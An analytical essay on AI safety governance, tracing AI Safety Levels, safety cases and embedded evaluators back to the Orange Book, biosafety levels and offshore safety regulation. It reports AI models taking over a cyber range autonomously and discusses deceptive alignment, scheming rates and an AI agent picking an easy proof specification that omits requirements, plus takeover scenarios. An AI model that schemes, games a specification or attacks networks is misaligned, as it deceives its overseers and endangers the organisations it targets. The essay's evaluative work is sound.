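A cyber range is an imitation computer network that people or programs can attack without harming anyone. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, uses ranges to measure how well AI can break into an organisation's network. It reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026) that both OpenAI models had taken over the range, a well-protected imitation company network with no deliberately planted way in. They did so in every completed run, without human help. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, had never succeeded. Claude Mythos Preview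 had become the first model to beat even the institute's small, weakly defended network only in April.

The exercise resembles the work of the tiger teams more than most chatbot tests do, because the target was a whole network, but nobody was defending that network. A mistake in the set-up also gave the models more initial access than the institute had intended. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, so the result shows what the models can do rather than what a customer could get them to do.

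The institute was testing the attacker, so Schell's argument applies in reverse. A failed attack might mean only that the testers had given the model poor tools or too little time, so GPT-5.6 Sol may be more capable than its record suggests. A successful attack shows that the model can succeed under the same conditions. The institute considers the result to support OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models, though the result does not show how they would perform against alert defenders.

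The median cost of a run with GPT-6.2 Astra was $168, so a company could attack a copy of its own network 100 times for about $17,000. A human team would probably make far fewer attempts for the same money. Repetition would reduce the chance that a clean result was luck, but 100 runs of one model share the same blind spots, which makes them less informative than 100 independent attempts. A criminal might still get in with a different model, or with a stolen copy of the same model and a better plan of attack.

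## Certified levels of security and safety

Roger Schell had argued for years that break-in tests could never show a computer to be secure. In 1981 he became deputy director of the Pentagon's new Computer Security Center. Its staff would study how a commercial system worked and place it in one of seven predefined classes, so buyers would not have to guess how skilled a team of break-in testers had been.

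### The Orange Book

The centre set out the classes in its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, nicknamed the Orange Book after its cover. Lipner (2015), in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*, dates its publication to August 1983, while MacKenzie and Pottinger treat the 1983 text as a final draft and the 1985 text as the definitive version. NIST (1985) lists the 1985 version with the date 26 December.

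The Pentagon had earlier paid contractors to build secure systems, whereas the centre evaluated companies' ordinary products. Admiral Inman had kept the centre inside the NSA and away from the National Bureau of Standards. It took the name National Computer Security Center in 1985, partly in the hope of serving civilian agencies and banks too. Civil libertarians objected, and Congress made the NSA abandon the more controversial parts of this plan. The Computer Security Act of 1987 gave the Bureau, rather than the NSA, responsibility for standards for unclassified federal computers.

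Each class added requirements to the one below it. The last column, from Lipner's figures, includes repeat evaluations of new versions.

| Class | Main requirement | Evaluations, 1984–1998 |
|---|---|---|
| D | None; for systems that failed to reach a higher class | – |
| C1 | Users can control who opens their files | 1 |
| C2 | The system records what each user does and clears leftover data before reusing storage | 32 |
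| B1 | Files carry classification labels, and users cannot waive the rules attached to them | 28 |
| B2 | The makers supply a formal model of the security rules | 6 |
| B3 | They argue convincingly that the system's specification fits the model | 5 |
| A1 | They demonstrate this fit with approved proof software | 4 |

A higher rating usually meant more security functions and better evidence that they worked, but the step from B3 to A1 added only evidence.

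The book came from people who had worked together for years and shared a vocabulary, but others had to apply its criteria. An early draft gave IBM's RACF, an add-on security product, as an example of class C2, yet in 1984 the evaluators put it in C1. According to Lipner, people at the time blamed the lower rating on RACF's failure to clear leftover data; IBM's engineers thought clearing it would slow the machine too much. Evaluators and manufacturers argued over such points in an online forum that collected more than 2,500 entries, though the evaluators had the final say. They disagreed, for example, about whether a system had to keep records on operators who could walk up to the machine.

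### Two to six lines a day

Formal verification is a mathematical proof, usually checked by a computer, that a design or program has a stated property. In 1979, Grace Nibaldi of MITRE proposed that evaluators eventually demand formal verification for whole systems. The fourth level of her scheme required a proof that the specification obeyed the security model. The fifth extended the proof to the source code, and the sixth extended the analysis to the machine code that the computer runs. Drafts of the Orange Book kept a class A2 for proven code, but the published version reduced it to speculation about what might lie "beyond A1".

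Proving that code was correct took too much labour. The Encrypted Packet Interface, a security program of just over 4,000 lines, was one of the few early projects that anyone finished. MacKenzie and Pottinger quote an estimate that highly trained specialists had verified 2 to 6 lines per working day, and that fewer than 200 people could do such work. The security kernel that the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) later wrote for its VAX computers had almost 50,000 statements. At the same rate, one specialist would have needed 8,000 to 25,000 working days to verify it, or roughly 40 to 110 years.

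Robert Boyer and J Moore, two specialists in automated proof, called the retreat to verifying only designs a "travesty of mathematical proof". They argued in 1985 that a program should not be trusted until someone has shown that the running code implements the verified design. Peter Neumann of SRI thought that proving code was pointless if the specification was wrong, and that work on the specification would expose the most flaws for the effort. He added that a manufacturer would be three or four versions ahead by the time anyone had proved everything.

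SDC's experience supports both sides. On Autodin II, a military network, its mathematicians wrote a formal specification while programmers wrote the code. The programmers departed from the design and finished first, so the mathematicians derived the specification from the code. On Blacker, a later network security system, SDC had the mathematicians read the programmers' work, and they found mistakes early. Neumann was right that formal work could improve a design, but only if programmers and mathematicians worked together. Boyer and Moore were also right about the certificate, because a buyer's "verified" product might still contain any number of programming errors.

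### Too few buyers

Honeywell's SCOMP was the first system to reach A1. The company sold fewer than 30 and never recovered its costs. When it planned a version for newer hardware, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would enlarge the market by at most 5 per cent compared with B3, so Honeywell stopped the formal work.

DEC conceived its VAX kernel in 1981 and had a prototype running by 1984, but full trials with customers did not begin until late 1989. The engineers were confident that it would earn an A1 rating, but by late 1989 its intended hardware was slow and expensive compared with newer models, it could not connect to an Ethernet network, and customers were replacing time-sharing machines with workstations. American export controls would have hampered sales even to close NATO allies. Steven Lipner, the manager responsible, cancelled the product in 1990.

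Highly secure systems had become expensive partly because few people bought them. Evaluation could take years (five for Blacker, which received its A1 rating in 1991), so products were out of date when they reached the market. Government agencies asked for strong security in their tenders but often waived the requirement later. These waivers kept sales low and prices high, which gave other agencies a reason to waive the requirement too.

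The centre lowered its target, and a 1987 policy required agencies handling national security information to use C2 systems, under the slogan "C2 by '92". The number of evaluations rose sharply in the following years. But commercial customers did not want classification labels. In a Naval Research Laboratory experiment, an e-mail system built on the Bell–LaPadula rules had proved almost unusable. Schaefer, who helped write the Orange Book, points out that its classes applied to standalone computers, while by 1990 more and more computers were networked.

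Lipner concludes that the Orange Book did more harm than good by drawing researchers and companies into work that nobody used. He cancelled the VAX kernel, so he has an interest in blaming weak demand. Some of his colleagues believed there were enough buyers, but Honeywell's sales make weak demand a more credible explanation.

### Functions without assurance, and the reverse

European officials, especially in Britain, noticed another flaw in the Orange Book, which reserved its strongest assurance for systems that also had labels, audit records and other required features. A device that carries data from an unclassified network to a secret one, and can carry nothing back, is ideal for mathematical proof because it has a single function and little or no software. But such simple devices could not qualify, and engineers had to attempt proofs on systems with tens of thousands of lines of code.

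The Europeans therefore rated functions and assurance separately. At the end of the 1990s, an international standard called the Common Criteria replaced both the Orange Book and its European counterpart. It mostly keeps the two ratings separate. The maker of the one-way device lists what the device does, then chooses how strictly evaluators should check it, on a scale from EAL1 to EAL7.

The change made ratings harder for buyers to use. A programme manager who did not understand the B2 requirements could still know when to buy a B2 system, but under the new approach he had to read the list of functions to learn what a high rating covered. One of the people behind the Orange Book complained in 1992 that, under a similar American draft, buyers would pick and choose and "get hurt real bad".

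According to Lipner, evaluated products were also no harder to break into than others. In 2014 the American body that runs Common Criteria evaluations announced that examining whole operating systems was not worth the expense, and limited itself to testing specified features. Baker, in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, calls the effort to secure computers through standards and tests "at best a partial success".

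### Biosafety levels

The best-known safety levels in AI have a different origin, in biology. In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice DNA from one organism into another. A group led by Paul Berg of Stanford University worried that a bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and infect people. In July 1974 they asked colleagues to postpone the riskiest experiments. The following February, about 140 people met at Asilomar in California to agree on conditions for resuming the work.

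The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, issued guidelines in June 1976 with two scales. The first, P1 to P4, rated the laboratory, from an ordinary bench to a sealed suite with airlocks. The second, EK1 to EK3, rated how unlikely the host bacterium was to survive outside the laboratory. Researchers could make up for a lower level on one scale with a higher level on the other. To insert DNA from a monkey, they needed either a P4 laboratory with an EK2 host or a P3 laboratory with an EK3 host.

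The guidelines were binding only on institutions that took NIH money. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, the city council halted the riskier experiments until a panel of residents had heard the evidence, and the panel let them go ahead with extra precautions. Starting in 1978, the NIH relaxed its rules as experience suggested that the danger was smaller than Berg's group had feared.

In 1984 the NIH and the Centers for Disease Control published four biosafety levels for microbiology in general. Level 1 is for microbes that do not normally make healthy adults ill. Level 4 is for viruses such as Ebola, which are often fatal and then had no vaccine or treatment. Staff at Level 4 handle the viruses in sealed cabinets or wear suits with their own air supply.

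### AI Safety Levels

In an earlier account of its policy, Anthropic described its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) as "inspired by Biosafety Levels", starting with ASL-1 for systems such as chess programs. Anthropic borrowed the numbering and the principle that precautions should increase with the danger. No comparable evidence links the ASLs to the Orange Book, so the resemblance between those two scales is a later analogy.

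The practice differs from a laboratory's in two ways. Biologists mostly assign a level to an organism whose effects they know from past infections, whereas the developer of a new AI model has to discover what it can do. A laboratory also tries to keep the organism inside, while Anthropic sells access to its models and so has to prevent misuse by customers as well as theft.

In the first edition, from 2023, "ASL" could mean either a type of model or a set of safeguards. Since October 2024 it has meant only a set of safeguards. ASL-3 has a security standard against theft and a deployment standard against misuse, which includes filters on questions and answers about biological weapons.

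Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which took effect on 14 May 2025, narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that a biological attack was more likely to involve many people using a trick to get past the filters than one employee stealing the model. Eight days after the change took effect, the company applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4. The reasoning may well have been sound, but Anthropic was able to rewrite the definition of ASL-3 just before applying it, whereas IBM could only argue with the evaluators about what C2 meant.

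Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, uses AI Safety Levels (ASLs) only to describe safeguards already in place. Anthropic found a fixed list of controls too rigid for more capable models, so the policy instead describes what a developer should be able to argue about the risk. It also separates what Anthropic plans to do from what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do, because Anthropic does not want to fall behind less careful rivals.

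The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls Anthropic's new policy a plan of action rather than a set of commitments. This is mostly fair, though slightly too harsh. Anthropic promises to report on its risks every three to six months. It also promises to delay development if it has a highly capable model, no competitor is close and it cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. But Anthropic decides for itself whether a competitor is close.

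### RAND's levels

Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024), in RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, defined five security levels by the strongest attacker that a developer could probably stop from stealing a model:

| Level | Attacker | Budget up to |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | One amateur working for several days | $1,000 |
| SL2 | One professional working for several weeks | $10,000 |
| SL3 | Ten experienced professionals working for several months | $1 million |
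| SL4 | 100 specialists working for a year, as in a routine operation by a leading state | $10 million |
| SL5 | 1,000 specialists working for years, as in such a state's top-priority operation | $1 billion |

ASLs and RAND's security levels measure different things, so an ASL-3 model does not necessarily have SL3 security. An ASL describes the safeguards around a model, including those against misuse, much as a biosafety level describes the precautions in a laboratory. A RAND level describes the kind of thief the safeguards should stop. An Orange Book class rated a product's functions together with the evidence for them. None of these levels gives a probability of harm, though Safety Integrity Levels come closest because they limit how often a device may fail.

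Anthropic's current policy uses both ASLs and RAND's levels. For a model that could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new biological weapon, the policy recommends that the industry adopt security roughly equal to SL4. For its own model of this kind, Anthropic promises only protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to more kinds of use. The policy prints the recommendation and the plan side by side, so readers can see the gap between them, but they can't tell how large it is because there is no agreed method for converting one scale into the other.

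### Evaluators inside the company

The Orange Book's evaluators worked for the government, and manufacturers could not replace them with more lenient ones, whereas AI developers choose their evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a team from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, would have access much like an employee's. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR staff received company computers, desks and internal tools. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can remove details in a few categories, such as customer data and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a cut was justified. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic sorts its evaluators into three tiers, with METR alone at the top. Those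 in the middle tier see less but may publish without approval, while those in the lowest, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, need permission to publish. OpenAI has promised to bring in outside evaluators in a similar way.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks because a bank understands its own risks better than any outsider. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, the company concedes that the parallel is imperfect. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects that big banks get teams of examiners with decades of established procedure, and that six people cannot audit a frontier developer. The main difference is legal, however, and more staff would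 not remove it. Bank examiners work for an authority that can order the bank to change, and the bank cannot send them away. METR is at Anthropic by invitation and can publish a warning but not stop a release.

Money is another difficulty. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for evaluations, although developers give it free use of their models (NDTV, *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*). Anthropic pays its other embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) notes that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards exist for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it.

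METR's earlier work still shows what access can achieve. A company can meet Anthropic's capability threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, one of several thresholds, if progress runs at twice the earlier rate and AI is plausibly a large part of the reason. At twice the rate, two years of progress fit into one. If a normal year triples computing power and makes its use three times as efficient, the combined gain is 9-fold, and a year at twice the rate would bring a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

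METR studied internal data that Anthropic provided over about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October. On 5 November it reported that the company had made as much progress on standard tests in the past year as in the two years before. In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold. Anthropic's redactions kept METR from publishing its more detailed estimates of the acceleration.

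Five days later, Anthropic told prospective investors in a filing that it had met the research threshold, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). It based this judgement on its overall rate of progress and on the models it expected to build. The day before the filing, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold. Both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the company's overall progress and future models. Orange Book evaluators did not face this problem because they rated finished products. Outsiders could compare Anthropic's judgement with METR's, which was based on much of the same data, though the sequence does not prove that METR changed Anthropic's mind.

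Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. None of the evaluators could order such a pause or prevent Anthropic from ending it.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, extends outside evaluation to more companies. UA.News lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI as signatories. According to Anthropic, they pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, although standards for such work did not yet exist. The Orange Book's criteria, by contrast, were developed over about four years before the first evaluation, and manufacturers still argued with evaluators about what the words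 meant. The accord's auditors will start with less guidance, and the companies' commitments are voluntary.

### When proof becomes cheap

In 2009 a group in Australia led by Gerwin Klein proved that the code of a small kernel called seL4, about 8,700 lines, does what its specification requires. The Orange Book had given up on this kind of proof. The work took about 20 person-years, or roughly two lines per person per working day, so verifying a line of code took almost as much labour as it had in the early 1980s.

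AI has changed this, because models can now write machine-checked proofs at far lower cost. If they can do so for a whole kernel within days, a manufacturer could repeat the proof for each new version, which would greatly weaken Neumann's point about new versions. Honeywell's extra 5 per cent of the market might also have been worth having if the proof had cost very little.

Making proofs easier to produce would not make people want classification labels in their e-mail, or show that a specification is the right one. McLean's System Z satisfied the Basic Security Theorem but let everyone read everything. An AI agent told to finish a proof might likewise choose a specification that is easy to satisfy but leaves out important requirements. People would still have to read the specification, which can run to thousands of lines for a large system.

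For a trained model, the difficulty is writing a specification at all. A sorting program is correct if its output is in order and contains exactly the items it received, and a mathematician can state that in two lines. Nobody can state in mathematics what it means never to help someone make a biological weapon, because the same chemistry lesson might help one reader and be useless to another.

A model is still a precise mathematical function, so researchers can prove some things about it. For a picture *x* and a model *f* that names what is in it, they can sometimes prove that *f(x′) = f(x)* for every picture *x′* in which each pixel differs from the same pixel in *x* by at most a small, invisible amount. The proof does not cover other pictures or larger changes, such as an attacker knocking over a stop sign that the model is meant to recognize.

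The ambition behind A1 is more realistic for the ordinary software around a model. A developer could keep the weights behind a small program that releases a copy only if two authorised employees have approved that transfer. This rule is precise enough to prove that the program follows it, and the program could be much smaller than the VAX kernel. A thief would have to corrupt two employees, impersonate them or exploit a flaw in the hardware, none of which the proof covers. The proof also wouldn't cover what the model might tell a customer, so the developer has to rely on tests, monitoring and argument for that.

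## The safety case

British law requires an oil company to argue that its platform is safe, in the form of a safety case, and a regulator who finds the argument inadequate can stop the work. The law requires an argument rather than proof because the company cannot prove that the platform will never catch fire, just as an AI developer cannot prove how a model will respond to a customer.

Older rules mostly told companies what to do, and lawyers call such rules prescriptive. In *Safety Cases* (Wilkinson, 2002), an Australian offshore safety official quotes British regulations of 1965 that banned using a power press after a tool change until an appointed person had tested every safety device. Inspectors enforced these rules actively, and many people credited them with a sharp fall in accidents. A goal-setting rule states the required result and leaves the method to the company. The Factories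 Act of 1961, for example, required employers to fence dangerous machinery securely but did not specify how.

Prescriptive rules work less well on unusual installations. *Moving From SMS to Safety Case* (Zotov, 2021) describes an offshore platform where a rule required water spray over the whole production deck. Pumps could raise only a limited amount of sea water to that height, so the company needed fine nozzles to cover the whole deck, and corrosion kept blocking them. Workers cleared the blocked nozzles at each inspection, but others had blocked by the next. Most of the deck could not sustain a fire. Larger nozzles over just the few dangerous areas would have protected the crew better but broken the rule.

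### From reactors to Piper Alpha

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the first formal safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965, when the Nuclear Installations Act required every plant to have a licence. The date is approximate because the duty to produce a safety case comes from the licence's standard conditions, not from the Act itself.

The chemical industry came next, after two accidents. An explosion at Flixborough in England killed 28 workers in 1974, and a plant at Seveso in Italy released the poison dioxin in 1976. A European directive followed, and from 1984 British manufacturers had to write safety reports on their most hazardous sites, though these rules did not apply offshore.

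On 6 July 1988, gas exploded on Piper Alpha, a North Sea platform that Occidental operated. The fires that followed destroyed the platform, and 167 men died. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, blamed failures of communication and weak management. According to Hansard (1990), the parliamentary record, government inspectors had visited regularly and found deficiencies. Occidental had also been convicted over a fatal accident in 1987, in which its permit-to-work system had broken down. Workers use such a system to check which equipment others have taken out of service. Investigators identified possible failings in the same system as a factor in the 1988 disaster, so the conviction had not made the company fix it.

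Cullen's report of November 1990 made 106 recommendations. The main one was for each operator to assess its own installation and submit a safety case to the regulator. The case had to cover the company's management of safety, its control of major hazards, and means of shelter and escape. No new installation could start work until the regulator had accepted its case. The government agreed, and new regulations followed in 1992.

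Barrell (1992), who headed the new offshore regulator, explains in *Control of Major Hazards Offshore* how the offshore rules went beyond those for chemical plants. A chemical manufacturer only had to supply certain information, whereas an offshore operator had to prove that its arrangements were adequate and that it had taken every reasonably practicable measure. Once the regulator had accepted a safety case, it was an offence to run the platform in any way that departed from it. Cullen also kept some prescriptive rules, as Wilkinson later pointed out in reply to Nancy Leveson's criticism of safety cases.

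Cullen thought a safety case should first satisfy the operator that its installation was safe, and only then the regulator. Wilkinson gives examples of what operators learned. One operator moved its living quarters to a separate structure, joined to the platform by a 70-metre bridge. Another discovered long stretches of pipe without emergency shutdown valves and spent about £6 million on the problem.

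These are a supporter's examples, and better evidence is scarce. Sujan, Habli and colleagues (2016), in *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?*, reviewed six British industries and called for more research on whether the method works and what it costs. The offshore record could not show by itself whether safety cases work, because the government also planned to raise the regulator's budget from £13 million to £35 million in four years. Any fall in accidents might have been due to the extra inspectors.

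### A safety case for a booking chatbot

The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022) describes a trail "from safety claims through arguments to evidence". A claim is a statement about the system, such as "the valve opens when the vessel overheats". Evidence might be a record of tests. The argument explains why those tests support the claim, for example that the engineers ran them at the temperatures the vessel will reach. A **defeater** is a reason the claim might be false or the evidence inadequate.

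Suppose a clinic wants a chatbot that books, moves and cancels appointments for adult patients. Its main claim is that the chatbot is acceptably safe for those tasks, at that clinic, while a nurse is on duty. Three smaller claims support it:

| Claim | Argument | Evidence | Defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot gives no medical advice | The model can only choose among 40 replies written by the clinic | The program's code | "That's fine" is advice if the patient has just asked about stopping a drug |
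| Emergencies reach the nurse | A filter checks every message before the model answers | The filter caught all 600 invented emergencies in a test | Staff wrote the test messages, and a real patient may describe a heart attack as indigestion |
| The chatbot still behaves as it did in testing | The clinic repeats the tests before any change | The supplier's contract and the test records | The supplier may change the model without telling the clinic |

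The clinic expects 50 emergency messages a year, and the health authority will tolerate one missed emergency in ten years, so the filter can miss no more than 0.2 per cent of emergencies. A perfect score on 600 emergency messages is not enough to show this. A filter that misses 0.5 per cent would still have about a 5 per cent chance of catching all 600, since 0.995⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05, so the clinic can be reasonably confident only that the filter misses fewer than 0.5 per cent. At that rate it would miss 50 × 0.005 = 0.25 emergencies a year, or one every four years. Showing with the same confidence that the filter meets the authority's limit would take about 1,500 emergency messages without a miss.

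The clinic could answer the defeater about indigestion by testing the filter on what real patients said when they called with emergencies. More invented messages would not answer it. The clinic could also put a button for reaching the nurse on every screen, which would help even when the filter failed.

If the clinic later lets the chatbot answer questions about medicines, the first claim becomes false and the clinic needs a new case. The filter may work as before, but a wrong answer about a dose could now harm a patient.

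### The Nimrod

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft with a recently completed safety case, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. It exploded, killing all 14 people aboard. Fuel had leaked onto a pipe at about 400 degrees, in a compartment that had no fire suppression and that the crew could not reach.

The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister and later a judge, to investigate. The London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance* quotes his 2009 report, which called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The safety case had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, drew it up with a Ministry of Defence team, and the company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser.

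Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, reports that nobody who flew or maintained the aircraft at its home base had helped to write the safety case, and very few people there knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a slide presentation. In the case, 40 per cent of the risks were still open or lacked proper safeguards, including the one that destroyed the aircraft.

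Haddon-Cave found that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. But the aircraft was ageing and the Air Force was using it more heavily, so its early record was a poor guide to its later safety. Fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s had also come to seem normal.

The safety case format encourages confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes, because the writer starts with the claim that the system is safe and then collects support. Haddon-Cave complained that many military safety cases were self-fulfilling for this reason. Others were too long to read, or gave trivial hazards as much space as deadly ones. He called the result "paper safety". Some diagrams of the arguments were yards long, and he warned that their complexity gave false comfort.

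He still considered safety cases invaluable and wanted the armed forces to keep them. He proposed calling them "risk cases", so that writers would have to show how they controlled the risks instead of assuming safety. He also said they should be short, and that the people who operate and maintain the equipment should have a major part in writing them. Feakins and colleagues report that the Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them.

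Khlaaf and Myers West are too optimistic in thinking that defeaters dealt with the problem of confirmation bias long ago. A writer who is sure the aircraft is safe can list only the defeaters he knows how to answer. An outside reviewer may not help either, since the Nimrod's safety case had one. Nobody asked the mechanics who dealt with the aircraft's fuel leaks to write the defeaters, though they would have been better placed to do it.

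### Safety cases for AI since 2024

In 2024 Joshua Clymer and colleagues proposed safety cases for advanced AI, citing a review by Sujan and colleagues of the method's use in six British industries. A second paper that year, by Marie Buhl and colleagues, took its definition of a safety case from a Ministry of Defence standard. The UK AI Security Institute made safety cases a research programme, and its staff based templates on Clymer's work. According to Feakins and colleagues, Anthropic and Google have referred to these papers in their own safety frameworks. These citations provide a documented link between the "safety case" in Google's glossary and British industry, which the glossary alone could not.

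One of the institute's templates sets out an "inability" argument about cyberattacks. The developer identifies what a model would have to do to cause serious harm, tests it on similar tasks, and uses its failures as evidence that it cannot cause that harm. This argument no longer works for the strongest models, since GPT-6 Astra has taken over the institute's hardest practice network. Developers of those models have to argue that safeguards will hold, which is harder because an attacker can keep looking for a way around them.

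Ibrahim Habli, who helped write the review that Clymer cited, also wrote *Clear, Compelling Arguments* with Feakins and another colleague. The paper concludes that AI researchers have adopted the name and basic idea of a safety case but left out much of the practice. Engineers start a safety case when they start the design and keep it up to date until they scrap the system, whereas AI researchers have mostly written about the decision to release a finished model. The paper draws a comparison with aviation, where an aircraft is safe to fly because of decisions made throughout its design, and not just because it didn't crash in tests. Feakins and colleagues also found a template in which test results supported a claim directly, with no argument for why those results were enough.

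The criticism is fair, though an AI developer has less control over its product than an aircraft designer has. An engineer can calculate how a thicker wing spar will change the load the wing can bear, but a developer who removes dangerous biology from the training data has to test the model to find out what dangerous information it can still provide. A safety case for AI will therefore rely more on testing than one for an aircraft, even if it begins with the design.

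OpenAI has since moved towards making safety cases earlier, during training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. Ideally these would be full safety cases, which OpenAI called "an aspirational north star", though it conceded that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be hard. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines do not cover the use of models inside or outside the company. By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the new processes the company had introduced.

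Anthropic instead publishes periodic Risk Reports. According to thezvi, these cover threat models, evidence, safeguards and reviews of past decisions, which also go into a safety case.

Most of the "safety cases" that AI researchers and developers have published are sketches, templates or guidelines. Companies may have fuller cases that they keep private, as is usual in older industries. But a North Sea operator has to show its confidential case to a regulator who can stop the platform from operating.

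### Can a general-purpose model have one?

Khlaaf and Myers West make two objections to the way AI companies use safety cases. First, a safety case can show that a system meets a limit but cannot set the limit. They quote an edition of Google's framework that refers to "a robustness target set based on a safety case", and argue that this reverses the order. In the example of the clinic, the authority could not have used test messages, however many, to decide that one missed emergency in ten years was tolerable. If the clinic had chosen the limit after seeing its results, it could have allowed one missed emergency every four years and passed.

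British operators have more say in how much risk remains than this objection suggests. Beneath the upper limit, they must reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, and they argue in the safety case how far that is, though the regulator can reject their reasoning. Google's April 2026 edition comes closer to the older usage, with a safety case for the remaining risk. But Google still decides for itself whether to accept that risk, so the objection about who sets the limit still applies.

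The second objection is that a safety case needs a defined use. Khlaaf and Myers West point out that aviation authorities certify a particular design against particular requirements, and have no test for vehicles in general. A language model may be used to book medical appointments or to help select military targets, and a wrong answer that would only annoy a patient could kill someone in a war. They conclude that nobody can establish that such a model is safe without specifying its use.

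Feakins and colleagues reply that the method can be adapted, and sketch a safety case to show how. They start from the claim that a frontier AI system "does not lead to catastrophic impact" and break it down into claims about two hazardous events. In the first, the model helps somebody make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. In the second, deceptive alignment, the model only appears to share its developers' aims. For each event, they set out separate arguments about development, release and later monitoring. As an example of how a developer might reduce a risk, they cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI testing organisation, that cut the rate of scheming from over 10 per cent to under 1 per cent. The developer would then have to decide whether to accept the remaining risk.

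This answers the complaint that AI safety cases begin too late, but it does not fully answer Khlaaf and Myers West. The main claim does not specify what the model will be used for and, like the company commitments they criticised, leaves the probability and the catastrophe undefined. A rate below 1 per cent is also hard to interpret without knowing how often the model will have the chance to scheme. At 0.5 per cent, a model with 1,000 chances a day would scheme about five times a day.

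The adaptation is more convincing for a single hazard that is much the same in every use. Instructions for making a nerve agent are dangerous whether they come from a tutoring program or a booking service. A developer could define the setting by who has access to the model and which safeguards are running, and argue that the chance of the model giving such instructions is below a stated limit. The developer would have to revise the case whenever it changed the safeguards or opened the model to new users.

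Such a case would not cover missed heart attacks. Older industries handle this by writing one case for a piece of equipment and another for the service that uses it. The developer could supply the first, covering weapons and theft of the model, and the clinic would write the second for its own patients. An army that wanted to use the same model to choose targets could reuse the developer's evidence about theft, but would have to start again on almost everything else.

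## Catastrophic risk and the nuclear comparison

A developer writing a safety case about biological weapons has to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. RAND analysts had the same difficulty in the 1950s, when much of their work concerned nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union. Boeing's engineers could look up how often a relay failed, but RAND's analysts had no comparable data on hydrogen bomb attacks between governments.

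### Scenarios and pooled guesses

Herman Kahn, a physicist at RAND, wrote **scenarios**, which are detailed but invented sequences of events. He took the word from the film industry. A scenario might begin with an uprising in East Germany, and Kahn would then ask at each step what the two governments knew and what they could do next. In a table in his book *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), he estimated that the American economy would take one year to recover from a war with 2 million dead, ten years with 20 million and a century with 160 million. Kahn wanted to show that some nuclear wars would be much worse than others, and that preparation could therefore make a difference. James Newman, who reviewed the book for Scientific American, called it a tract on mass murder. No country had ever recovered from such a war, so Kahn could not check his estimates against a real case.

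Adding detail makes a scenario more convincing but less likely to come true. If each of a scenario's ten steps has an 80 per cent chance of following from the one before, the whole scenario has a probability of 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. Scenarios are therefore better for finding decisions that somebody could change than for estimating how likely a disaster is.

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, follows a race between American and Chinese AI developers month by month, much as Kahn might have done. But *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) finds that people who discuss a sudden loss of control over AI tend to pay less attention to concrete scenarios. Its example has three stages: a superintelligent AI exists, it makes biological weapons and drones, and humanity dies out. Kahn would have wanted many more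 steps, to explain details such as who supplied the laboratory and why nobody noticed.

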